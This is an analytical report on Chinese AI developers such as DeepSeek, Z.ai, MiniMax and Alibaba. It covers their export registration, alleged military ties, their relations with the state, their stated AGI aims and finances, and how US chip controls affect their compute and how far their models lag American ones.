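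Registration for certain technology transfers began on the day the draft appeared, while public consultation ran until 15 November. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had cleared the process. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval. But 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reported that they had completed registration and gone through the compliance process for open release and overseas licensing. Officials who can approve a release can usually also refuse it, whereas registration may only require the company to tell the government what it is doing.

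MiniMax's registration covered some models it had not yet released, 财联社 reported. Officials therefore now hear about at least some releases in advance and have a chance to object. The founder of an AI startup told 财联社 that smaller companies had previously been cautious abroad because they had to guess what the rules allowed. Clearer rules could increase exports even as they give the state more control over them.

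### What BIS said about Z.ai

BIS put Z.ai and several subsidiaries on the Entity List in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It said they had advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research, but it did not publicly name a contract, an army customer or a military product.

A committee of officials from several US departments can put a company on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee does not have to publish those facts. It may have listed Z.ai because the company had a secret contract with the Chinese army, or because officials thought its research was useful to the army, whoever paid for it.

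Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis. It also said the listing would have no substantial effect, because the company had mastered the core technology of large models itself. Z.ai's origins at Tsinghua University, which does defence research, and its many government customers make some military connection plausible, but they do not show what the connection was.

Z.ai's listing for helping the Chinese army doesn't forbid Americans to buy from the company, so Amazon could add GLM-5.3 to its cloud service.

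### Other allegations of military ties

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) can use a developer's model without the developer's help or knowledge. A PLA hospital can download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own servers. A contractor can build a product around the weights, sell it to a PLA unit and keep all the revenue. By contrast, DeepSeek would be doing military work in the ordinary sense if its own engineers adapted a model for the PLA.

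Chinese military research has also used American models. In 2024, Chinese researchers, including some at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said it had not authorised the project. The use of a model in PLA research therefore does not by itself show that its developer works for the PLA.

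DeepSeek originally released its V3 model under terms that forbade military use, but it released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard set of terms with no such restriction. The change is weak evidence of military intentions. A company planning to work for the army might want to remove the ban, but so might one that wanted programmers to use its model without worrying about unusual terms, and R1's release was aimed at a worldwide audience.

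In June 2025, a senior US State Department official made the most serious allegation against DeepSeek, telling Reuters that the company had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this support went beyond the army's use of open models and included technology services for PLA research institutions. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the PLA and other parts of the defence industry. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

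The 150 mentions are less informative than they appear, because a tender can name DeepSeek when another company gets the contract. For example, a military hospital might ask for a server that can run DeepSeek, and the contract would go to the seller of the server. Reuters later reviewed PLA tenders from 2025 and found about a dozen that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. It also described defence companies and universities using DeepSeek in vehicles and battlefield planning. This is good evidence that the army and its suppliers like DeepSeek's models. The public evidence that DeepSeek itself provides services to the PLA is mainly the official's statement.

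Records of completed contracts are more useful than tenders because they name the winner. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's CSET analysed 2,857 award notices for AI-related PLA contracts from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State-owned defence groups and research institutes were important suppliers. But around three quarters of the organisations that had won at least two contracts were companies and other suppliers outside the traditional defence sector, many of them small and fairly new.

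The study supports the American view that the PLA buys AI widely from civilian companies. It also gives reason for caution about assuming that the frontier developers are involved. The PLA can choose among hundreds of small suppliers, many of which can build on free models, so it doesn't need DeepSeek or Moonshot to do the work. But award notices can't rule out any one developer's involvement, since the most sensitive contracts are secret and a winning company may subcontract part of the work.

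The allegations against Alibaba concern its cloud business and data as well as its models. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving technical support to PLA operations against targets in the United States, and of providing the Chinese authorities with customer data such as internet addresses and payment records. The newspaper could not independently verify the claims, and Alibaba called them completely false. If the memo is right, Alibaba directly helped the PLA, rather than only releasing a model that the army later downloaded. The US government has not published the intelligence behind the memo.

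The US Defense Department added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026. Tencent called its listing a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a supplier. Alibaba had said earlier in 2026 that there was no basis for including it and that it was not part of any military-civil fusion strategy.

A company can meet the legal definition of a Chinese military company without making weapons or selling to the PLA. The definition includes "military-civil fusion contributors", which can be companies that receive certain kinds of government help or have links to the industry ministry. In September 2025 a US judge rejected most of the Defense Department's arguments for listing the drone maker DJI but upheld the listing, partly because DJI held an official status that brought government benefits. Many successful Chinese technology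 companies have some status or subsidy of this kind.

The Defense Department cannot contract with companies on the list, and other American customers and investors may avoid them. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying to come off US lists, and removal was the request Graylin heard most often from Chinese contacts in Shanghai. Huawei did not ask for it, because it has accepted that its designation is permanent. The lobbying shows that Alibaba and Tencent care enough about their foreign business to spend effort on it, though it doesn't show that the allegations are false.

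### Instruments of the state, or businesses that bargain with it?

Some scholars think the distinction between private and state companies in China has lost much of its meaning. *Party-State Capitalism in China* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2021) describes a system in which the Party has come to put its political security ahead of economic growth, and private companies face growing pressure to show loyalty. On this view, the developers can make money as long as they are useful to the state, and officials can direct them whenever they consider it important.

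Angela Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) gives companies and lower officials a larger role. She describes a cycle in which regulators leave technology companies alone for years, partly because they want growth, then crack down abruptly once top leaders become concerned. Companies lobby between crackdowns, and officials often ease a crackdown when it damages the economy.

A company that obeys an order fits both accounts, because even a company that bargains will usually obey the law. Cases in which officials and companies seem to want different things are more useful for telling the accounts apart.

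| Issue | What officials seem to want | What the company wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Models that avoid forbidden topics | Fewer tests and restrictions | Companies comply |
| Manus | Chinese control of the technology | A sale to Meta | Officials order the sale undone |
| Foreign access to models | Sensitive technology kept at home | Sales and users abroad | Draft exempts APIs and public technology |
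| Alibaba's best models | Openness | Payment for its strongest model | Alibaba restricts them |

Officials got their way on content and on Manus, where political control or ownership of technology was at stake. They have been more accommodating about how companies sell their models. In July they were discussing limits on both open and closed models with the companies, but the October draft exempted API sales. That looks like successful lobbying by the developers, although officials had their own reasons for the exemption. They want foreigners to depend on Chinese AI, and selling through an API allows this without Chinese companies handing over the technology.

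The October draft suggests that officials would be comfortable with a closed flagship model, so Alibaba's partly closed models may not have been a setback for them.

Graylin offered three explanations for why developers in Shanghai denied any pressure to close their weights while the press was reporting that restrictions were under discussion. The developers may not have known, officials may have disagreed among themselves, or the restrictions may have been narrower than a general closure. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had reportedly been at the meetings, so only other developers, such as Moonshot, could have been unaware. The October draft fits the third explanation, but it does not rule out disagreement among officials, which could have led to the narrower plan.

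Developers have more room to bargain with local governments, whose leaders need the jobs, tax revenue and innovation that a successful AI company can bring to win promotion. Cities offer startups office space, some compute and access to senior officials. Companies told Graylin that this access was often the most valuable part. Both local and central governments have also sought shares in startups, but Graylin found that companies with plans abroad often resisted.

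DeepSeek accepted such shareholders in October 2026, the same month it became one of the first developers to complete the new export registration. MiniMax completed it at the same time, and both companies publish model weights and want foreign users. That is a simpler explanation for their early registration than a reward for taking state money, since no comparable state investment in MiniMax is publicly known.

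## How much does the aim of building AGI explain?

By the time DeepSeek took money from state-backed investors in October 2026, Liang Wenfeng had been saying for more than three years that he wanted to build AGI. Leaders of the other developers also talk about AGI. Such talk requires no sacrifice and may attract staff and investors, so it is more convincing when a company has given something up to pursue AGI.

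### What the leaders say they are building

Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reports that Liang gave two rare press interviews before R1 made him famous, both to the Chinese outlet Waves. In May 2023 he said that his new laboratory would work on AGI largely out of curiosity and was testing a guess that human intelligence might essentially be language. In July 2024 he said that AGI might take two, five or ten years. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

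Liang gave more detail in a four-hour online meeting with prospective investors in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. He has not confirmed it, but the state-owned news outlet Yicai treated a transcript of the meeting as genuine and reported that DeepSeek put AGI ahead of maximum profit, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

In the version translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang gave no test for when AGI has arrived. He expected a gradual process that could speed up once AI helped with the research. He thought the missing piece was continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works instead of staying fixed after training, but he admitted that nobody had found a method that works. He said DeepSeek's next model was meant first to help its own staff build the one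 after it, and second to be useful to customers.

Xue (2026), a vice president of MiniMax, told Fudan University's Shanghai Forum that the company had always defined AGI as an agent "capable of passing generalized Turing Tests", which means passing for a human in images, video and sound as well as text. Xue described five levels on the way to AGI: chatting, reasoning, carrying out tasks, innovating and running an organisation. OpenAI had used almost the same levels in 2024. But Xue also said that MiniMax's mission was to share the benefits of AI with everyone, and that it was not trying to become a super-intelligent machine.

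Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, is wary of the term "AGI". In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he argued that it has no agreed meaning, but that AGI is probably achievable if defined in concrete, practical terms. Z.ai still uses the term. In January 2026 it held a summit called AGI-Next with Tsinghua University, and the speakers included Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

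Yang told Tencent News in March 2024 that the point of AI was to change the world over the next ten to twenty years, not to find a marketable product in the next year or two. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has been more specific about what AGI means. In February 2025 he told investors that AGI was Alibaba's main goal, described it as AI with at least 80 per cent of human capabilities, and pointed out that wages make up about half of the world's economic output. That September he called AGI only a starting point toward superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people.

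Alvin Wang Graylin heard something closer to Wu's first description at the July 2026 conference in Shanghai. He wrote in Asia Society's report that Chinese laboratories generally take AGI to mean AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Such AI would be an extremely valuable product, so a company could pursue it purely for profit.

### DeepSeek's compute

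Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek uses more than 70 per cent of its compute for training. This does not by itself show that DeepSeek puts research ahead of customers, because OpenAI had a similar split in 2024, when it already had hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around US$5 billion on compute for research and development that year and about US$2 billion on compute for serving users, so research and development made up about 71 per cent of the total. Most of the research and development compute went to experiments, and only about a tenth went to the final training runs for models that OpenAI released.

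The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax also show far more spending on research than on the direct costs of what they sold. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and about 0.71 billion yuan on direct costs, while MiniMax spent US$297 million and US$96 million. Research made up about three quarters of the combined amount at each company. These figures include salaries, so they measure compute only roughly, but spending heavily on research seems to be normal for a developer whose next model costs far more than its current customers bring in.

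DeepSeek's treatment of its users was more unusual. A chip can process many people's requests together, which lowers the cost per token but makes everyone wait longer. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later*, DeepSeek did this to an extreme degree in 2025 to keep as much compute as possible for research. People who wanted faster answers could get the same model from another host. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked transcript, adds that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products altogether that year, but kept them because users were so loyal. Liang also told the investors that hallucination was a product problem that DeepSeek would fix, but that it was not a priority.

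By October 2026 DeepSeek was paying much more attention to service. It published the software it uses to run its models and said a single cluster was processing 155 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). It also calculated that each chip could bring in US$38 an hour at its off-peak prices, as 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* reported.

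That figure allows a rough estimate of how many chips DeepSeek needs for its paying customers, using Epoch AI's estimate of US$1 billion in annualised revenue:

US$38 × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ US$333,000 per chip per year

US$1,000 million ÷ US$0.333 million ≈ 3,000 chips

The US$38 is a best case, because it assumes the chip is busy all year and customers pay for every token. If DeepSeek earned a fifth as much per chip, it would need about 15,000 chips. It also needs chips to serve the many people who use its chatbot for free. Still, a company this efficient can build a large business while leaving most of its compute to its researchers, so the 70 per cent figure does not show that DeepSeek is giving up much revenue.

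### From no fundraising to a finance chief

Liang's old principle was "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", according to an article translated by Sinocism (2026). He refused to raise money even when R1's success would have made it easy. GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now* reported that Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies that tried to invest. *No Business Model*, an essay from that period, argued that the lack of outside money helped DeepSeek's research because nobody had to fight over whether to use chips for a new product or a new idea.

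Liang's refusal of the money is better evidence of his aims than anything he told Waves, though he could afford to refuse while High-Flyer was paying. He changed course in the spring of 2026. The Information attributed the change to DeepSeek's alarm at Anthropic's Mythos. According to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's biggest gap with the United States was in resources.

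DeepSeek had also lost some of its researchers to ByteDance and Xiaomi, Zhitong Caijing reported in September. At the time, DeepSeek had about 300 employees and had just announced plans to hire 150 more. A stock market listing would eventually let those who stay sell the shares that DeepSeek offers to retain them.

DeepSeek soon abandoned the rest of the old principle too. In July it was aiming to list in 2027 and was talking to accountants and banks about having its financial reports ready by the end of December, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. The leak then interrupted its second funding round. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company had told prospective investors it was suspending the deal. ChinaTalk said that Liang was reportedly furious and that he had also pushed back the listing.

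The delay was short. By mid-September DeepSeek had hired the broker Citic Securities to prepare a possible listing and planned to make Yan Wentao, a partner at the venture capital firm GL Ventures, its first chief financial officer, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026). In late November its Android app, where chat is still free, began showing users how many tokens each exchange had consumed and what they would have cost through the API, TMTPost reported. A "hello" would have cost 0.000528 yuan.

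All of this is consistent with Liang still caring about AGI. If he needs more chips and has to keep his researchers, he needs the money whatever his aim is. Asked how he would balance research against the stock market, he replied that "we want it all". He expected a few hundred million US dollars of revenue from businesses in 2026. He prefers not to put everything into selling API access yet, but said DeepSeek would do so if technical progress stopped, and he thought that would be enough to support a listed company.

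Graylin's remark that DeepSeek has "no conventional business model" was too strong by the autumn of 2026. The company had high API margins and rapidly growing sales, and was soon to have a finance chief.

### What 1,604 job postings show

Job advertisements provide evidence of companies' plans without relying on interviews with founders. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected the openings at six developers for Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, taking most of the counts from a snapshot on 23 June. They read the descriptions for clues about what each company was building and whom it hoped to sell to. They also checked for postings in eight areas: coding, role-play and companions, robotics, AI for science, cars, image and video generation, voice, and AI hardware.

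| | Areas with postings | Which |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 | Coding; role-play and companions |
| Moonshot | 3 | Coding; image and video generation; voice |
| MiniMax | 4 | Role-play and companions; AI for science; image and video generation; voice |
| Z.ai | 6 | All except cars and hardware |
| ByteDance | 7 | All except cars |
| Alibaba | 8 | All |

DeepSeek had the narrowest range, and only one of its 47 postings was in sales. This fits Liang's claim to care only about making models more intelligent, although DeepSeek's work on a role-play product fits it less well. The table's order also roughly follows the companies' size. Wu and colleagues think that large internet companies branch out because they have the suppliers for physical products and can afford bigger bets, while startups have to concentrate on software. If so, DeepSeek's range could be narrow simply because a company of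 300 people can't manage more.

The postings are more informative about customers. Most of Z.ai's openings for winning customers were in sales to businesses, while MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted marketing staff. Some of Z.ai's advertisements named government institutions and state-owned companies as target clients, and another was for someone to expand its business in the United States among the world's 500 largest companies. Recruiting for both makes most sense if Z.ai wants customers wherever it can find them. MiniMax had 16 openings in San Francisco and others in cities including Dubai and Mexico City.

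Job advertisements show where a company is short of people, which may not be where most of its people work. The survey found no coding posts at MiniMax, but Xue named coding as one of the company's areas of focus. MiniMax may already have had the coding team it needed. Vacancies also don't show how much compute each team gets. The lack of sales jobs in ByteDance's and Alibaba's model teams means little, because other departments may handle sales. The survey can also go out of date quickly, as DeepSeek's plan to hire 150 people came eleven weeks after it.

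### Is AGI a separate motive?

The AGI aim is fairly easy to separate from service to the state. The speakers in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* broadly agreed that China's national plan prioritizes wide use of AI over advancing the frontier, so a developer that only wanted to please officials would work on AI for factories and hospitals before continual learning. Liang was also talking about AGI well before R1 made DeepSeek a national success.

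The two aims can still support each other. ChinaTalk thinks Liang has partly settled into the role of national champion and sees value in helping China become technologically independent. He told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", but the national AI fund invested a billion yuan shortly afterwards. Graylin thinks DeepSeek's valuation depends partly on investors' belief that the state will support it. If so, the company's usefulness to the state helps pay for Liang's research.

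Separating the aim of building AGI from the pursuit of profit is harder. Liang wants to build coding agents first because they would speed up DeepSeek's research, but coding is also where customers already spend heavily. Xue of MiniMax, whose revenue comes largely from foreign customers and consumer apps, also argued that models can help build their successors. Liang also argues, according to ChinaTalk's summary, that a more capable model can wipe out products built on older technology. A patient investor who cared only about returns could accept that argument and neglect today's chatbot, as Liang did.

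Liang told investors that he absolutely did not believe model developers could take most of the profit from AI. This is the best evidence for a separate motive, because saying it could only have made fundraising harder. He argued that there were too many developers, separated only by time and cost. He expected three or four serious competitors to remain in China, with prices already low enough for a price war. He then put in 20 billion yuan of his own, although someone who expected only ordinary profits and wanted nothing else could have found a safer investment.

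His investment has done well so far, though. In June he paid 20 billion yuan for about 5 per cent of the company, which was then valued at 400 billion. Four months later, the second round valued it at about 509 billion before the new money, so his shares had gained roughly a quarter in value. Even ordinary profits might repay him if the industry becomes large enough.

Companies may also talk about AGI because it helps them hire and raise money. One of Alibaba's robotics job postings gave extra credit to applicants with a passion for AGI. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose about 9 per cent in a day after Eddie Wu's superintelligence speech in September 2025, though he had also promised more spending on AI. Investors have valued DeepSeek at a much higher multiple of its revenue than OpenAI, so they are paying for something other than DeepSeek's current sales.

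This objection is strongest for Alibaba, because growth in cloud computing is enough to explain its large investments and its decision to restrict its best models. It also applies to Z.ai and MiniMax, which were selling shares to the public while they described their progress towards AGI. It is less clear-cut for Moonshot, which cut back on advertising Kimi in early 2025 and concentrated on research. Moonshot probably lost users as a result, but ByteDance and Tencent were spending far more than it could match.

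The objection works less well against Liang's early statements. In May 2023 he told Waves that DeepSeek was talking to possible outside funders, but that many venture capitalists had reservations about research because they wanted quick commercialisation and an exit. Talk of AGI probably did little to win them over. But he also needed researchers, and the prospect of AGI may have helped him recruit them. Even if he chose the aim for that reason, it would now be hard to drop. DeepSeek lets its researchers spend about half their time on their own projects, according to ChinaTalk. People who joined for that freedom could leave for ByteDance if Liang turned the company into an ordinary seller of tokens.

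## What have the controls done to the developers' output and costs?

DeepSeek and the other developers each rely on one stock of chips to serve their researchers, paying customers and free users, and US controls make that stock smaller or more expensive. By late November 2026, Tencent and Alibaba had told investors to expect a delay or slower growth, and Reuters had reported trouble at Z.ai and Moonshot. Even so, by most measures the best Chinese models are within about eight months of the best American ones.

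### Dividing 100 units of compute

A developer that can't freely buy the best chips can pay more for the few it can get, or buy weaker ones. Two chips that each run at half the speed of one fast chip need more space and usually more electricity, and they lose time exchanging data. Either way, useful compute costs more, so a fixed budget buys less of it.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. It uses 60 of them for six months to build its next model, which takes 60 × 6 = 360 unit-months. It uses the other 40 to serve customers, and each of those units earns US$10 million a year. Now suppose the developer's supply of compute halves. The numbers in the table are invented.

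| | Units for the next model | Units for customers | Time to next model | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 60 | 40 | 6 months | US$400 million |
| Keep every customer | 10 | 40 | 36 months | US$400 million |
| Halve both | 30 | 20 | 12 months | US$200 million |
| Drop every customer | 50 | 0 | 7.2 months | nothing |

The developer finishes its next model late even if it gives up all its revenue, and if it keeps every customer, the model will probably be out of date before it is ready.

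The developer has some ways to make the choice less difficult. It could raise prices, as Z.ai did. In the third row, doubling prices would restore the lost revenue if no customers left. It could also let other companies host its model, or make the model more efficient so that 20 units do the work of 40.

An internet company with a large cloud business can more easily keep its model on schedule when chips are short, because it can cut rentals instead. Suppose it owns 1,000 units of computing capacity, trains its model on 60 and rents out the other 940. If it loses half its capacity, it can still train on 60 and rent out 440. The model is finished on time, but the rental business shrinks by 53 per cent. A startup that rents chips from such a company is in a worse position, because the owner may give its own model priority.

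This example ignores differences between chips. Training a large model takes thousands of fast chips working closely together, but smaller groups of weaker chips can often handle inference.

### What the companies reported in November 2026

BIS published its rule on remote access to American chips on 16 November. Four reports followed, some coming more directly from the companies than others.

| | Reported effect | Origin |
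|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Next Hunyuan model may take longer; no harm to the cloud business so far | Executives, on an earnings call on 18 November |
| Alibaba | Cloud growth may slow from 53 per cent to between 30 and 45 per cent | Chief executive Eddie Wu, after results on 19 November |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Unnamed people, to Reuters |
| Moonshot | Time between major models may double to a year or more | Unnamed people, to Reuters |

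Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had less advanced compute available, whether it rented or built overseas, according to *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (第一财经, 2026). He expected training to suffer but thought Chinese suppliers could fully support inference. Tencent's cloud growth rose from 21 to 35 per cent in the third quarter, partly because the company rented out chips (卫夕指北, *小微日活3000万*, 2026). This is the opposite of what happens to the cloud owner in the example, probably because Tencent is short of chips suited to training but has enough of the others to rent out.

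Alibaba's cloud and AI computing revenue was 61 billion yuan in the quarter, 凤凰网 reported. If it kept growing at 53 per cent, it would reach about 93 billion yuan a year later. At 30 to 45 per cent it would reach 79 to 88 billion, so the slowdown would reduce revenue in that quarter by 5 to 14 billion yuan. Wu also said that the company might reduce its long-term data centre plans. Sean (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud*, put these plans at 20 gigawatts of capacity and said they might shrink until Alibaba's own chips were ready.

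Z.ai's GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters and was already behind schedule a week after the new chip rule took effect, according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. The same source said that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A few retellings did not separate the existing delay from this possible further one. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg broadcast, attributed Z.ai's delay to the latest restrictions. Z.ai did not immediately comment.

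Moonshot's delay is a forecast that assumes the company loses all its overseas compute. K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor would be due around January 2027 on Moonshot's usual six-month schedule. If training time depended only on compute, a doubling of that time would mean that at least half of Moonshot's training compute was abroad. This inference is crude, but it would explain why the rule worries the company so much.

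Executives have an incentive to blame US export controls when a model is late. But Tencent and Alibaba were speaking to shareholders, who can hold them accountable for what they say, and a company doesn't usually lower its growth forecast without a reason. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares still rose about 2 per cent the next morning, perhaps because its operating profit had more than quintupled.

### Higher prices and payment in advance

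By the time DeepSeek closed its second round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen to about 19 million yuan, according to The Information. Renting a B300 cost US$7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. The two prices can be compared:

19 million yuan ÷ 8 ≈ 2.4 million yuan, or about US$354,000 per chip

US$7.19 × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ US$63,000 rent per chip per year

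US$354,000 ÷ US$63,000 ≈ 5.6 years

An owner who had paid that much for a server would have to rent it out continuously for more than five and a half years to recover the price, even without counting the cost of electricity or a building. Few would go into business on those terms, so data centres renting at the index price must have paid much less for their chips. The index may not match what a large customer pays, but the difference is big enough to suggest that Chinese buyers pay a heavy premium.

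The rent had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, while data centres elsewhere in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The controls may therefore be making compute slightly cheaper for the Chinese developers' foreign rivals. Inside China, prices of controlled chips have risen, according to EconoTimes.

Tencent also had to pay about 86 billion yuan in advance in the third quarter. Without these payments, its free cash flow would have been 16.9 billion yuan instead of minus 69.1 billion. Over the quarter it went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan to net debt of 13.7 billion. 卫夕指北 reported that Tencent had since left some of its prepaid compute contracts, so it may get some of the money back.

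Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions and Z.ai's price increases are weaker evidence of the controls' effects. Use of their models was growing so fast that both companies might have run short of computing power even with a normal supply of chips.

### How much compute does China have?

Since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

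The estimate counts chips by the country where they end up. A chip in Malaysia that Moonshot rents does not count as Chinese, and many of the chips in Texas serve customers in other countries. So before the November rule, Chinese developers could use more compute than the 10 per cent suggests.

A researcher interviewed in the Bloomberg broadcast estimated that China's domestic compute comes in three roughly equal parts from Chinese-made chips, foreign chips bought under licence or before the controls, and chips obtained by evading the rules. The last part is the least certain because smugglers don't disclose their sales. If the estimate is right, China would have about a third less compute had everyone obeyed the controls.

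The gap also appears in individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released in November 2025. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, is about 16 times as high, at 6.6 × 10²⁵, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative.

### How far behind are the models?

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far Chinese models lag American ones on a given day, Epoch finds how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does that day, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

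The table adds later measurements. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Best Chinese and US models, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 (Epoch AI) | 14 months |
| December 2025 | Best Chinese and US models (Epoch AI) | about 8 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models (CAISI) | about 8 months |
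| Since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity only (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The December 2025 figure is based on the fact that no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. The two comparisons of open and closed models, from Epoch AI and from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, are only a fairly good substitute for comparing countries. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, but the comparisons leave out Alibaba's closed flagships.

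DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to current American models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, The Decoder reported. It nearly matched the best models only in mathematics. CAISI used nine tests in five fields, including two whose questions developers could not have seen in advance. That makes its result more convincing than results from tests a developer chose itself, though nine tests are a small sample.

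Nobody has measured Moonshot's K3 as thoroughly. Analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could cut the American lead to weeks. CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart tested K3's hacking ability in July, but their estimate is uncertain because it relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

The lag in months also depends on how one counts. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 108 in October. Counting from the January model, which the Chinese one beats, gives a lag of nine months. Epoch AI counts from the July model, which gives three. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through the scores, which gives about four.

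A lag measured in months can shrink because the leader is improving faster, even if the gap in ability stays the same. In December 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, then among the best Chinese models, was 8.7 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index. The average gap between open and closed models in 2026 has been almost the same, at 8 points, yet the lag is four months instead of eight. If the two comparisons are similar enough, most of the reduction in the lag comes from faster American progress.

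The gap looks smaller as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in spring 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The index used scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. The top models score around 1,500, so 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. Under the site's scoring formula, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small but real lead in ordinary conversation, and it is weak evidence about difficult research or coding.

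The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the gap between US and Chinese models on a set of harder tests fell from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. Such figures are hard to interpret when scores are high. If one model gets 97 of 100 questions right and another gets 94, their scores differ by about 3 per cent, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes.

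### Chips, money or memory?

Even without the controls, lower spending could explain most of the compute gap. On Rhodium's figures, Chinese spending on AI infrastructure this year is about 17 per cent of the American total. If Chinese companies got as much compute per dollar as American companies, China would have about 12 per cent of the world's compute, not much more than the 10 per cent it has now.

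This calculation probably gives too much weight to money. It compares one year's spending with chips delivered since 2022, and companies don't budget for chips they can't buy. Alibaba, for example, may now build less because of the US rule. A shortage of chips can also worsen the shortage of money, because a developer with less compute serves fewer customers and earns less revenue to spend on more compute.

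Chinese developers' low prices add to the problem, because American developers can earn more from each chip and so afford to pay more for the next one.

A worldwide shortage of memory chips has also raised server costs for everyone. Tencent's Lau described equipment prices in 2026 and 2027 as high and expected them to fall sharply in 2028. He evidently thinks at least some of today's cost is temporary, although cheaper Chinese chips could account for part of the fall he expects.

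These causes are easiest to separate in November 2026. Tencent and Alibaba lowered their expectations within three days of the new rule, too soon for their finances, the price war or the memory market to have changed much. Tencent's capital spending had just risen to more than six times its level a year earlier. By then, access to advanced chips limited at least the richest developers more than money did. The evidence for this is weaker in 2023 and 2024, when the startups had raised far less and Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad.

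We also can't yet use the recent model delays to estimate how large the effect is. A delay caused by limited access to chips may look the same as one caused by a failed training run, and only Z.ai's flagship has missed a date.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

DeepSeek's V3 model partly supports Chan's view that Chinese developers became efficient out of necessity. The company trained it on Nvidia's H800, which exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed of the unrestricted version. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage this traffic. They would have had less reason to do this with unrestricted chips.

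Other savings would appeal to any developer. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computation required. Google had published models that used this method before the United States restricted AI chips.

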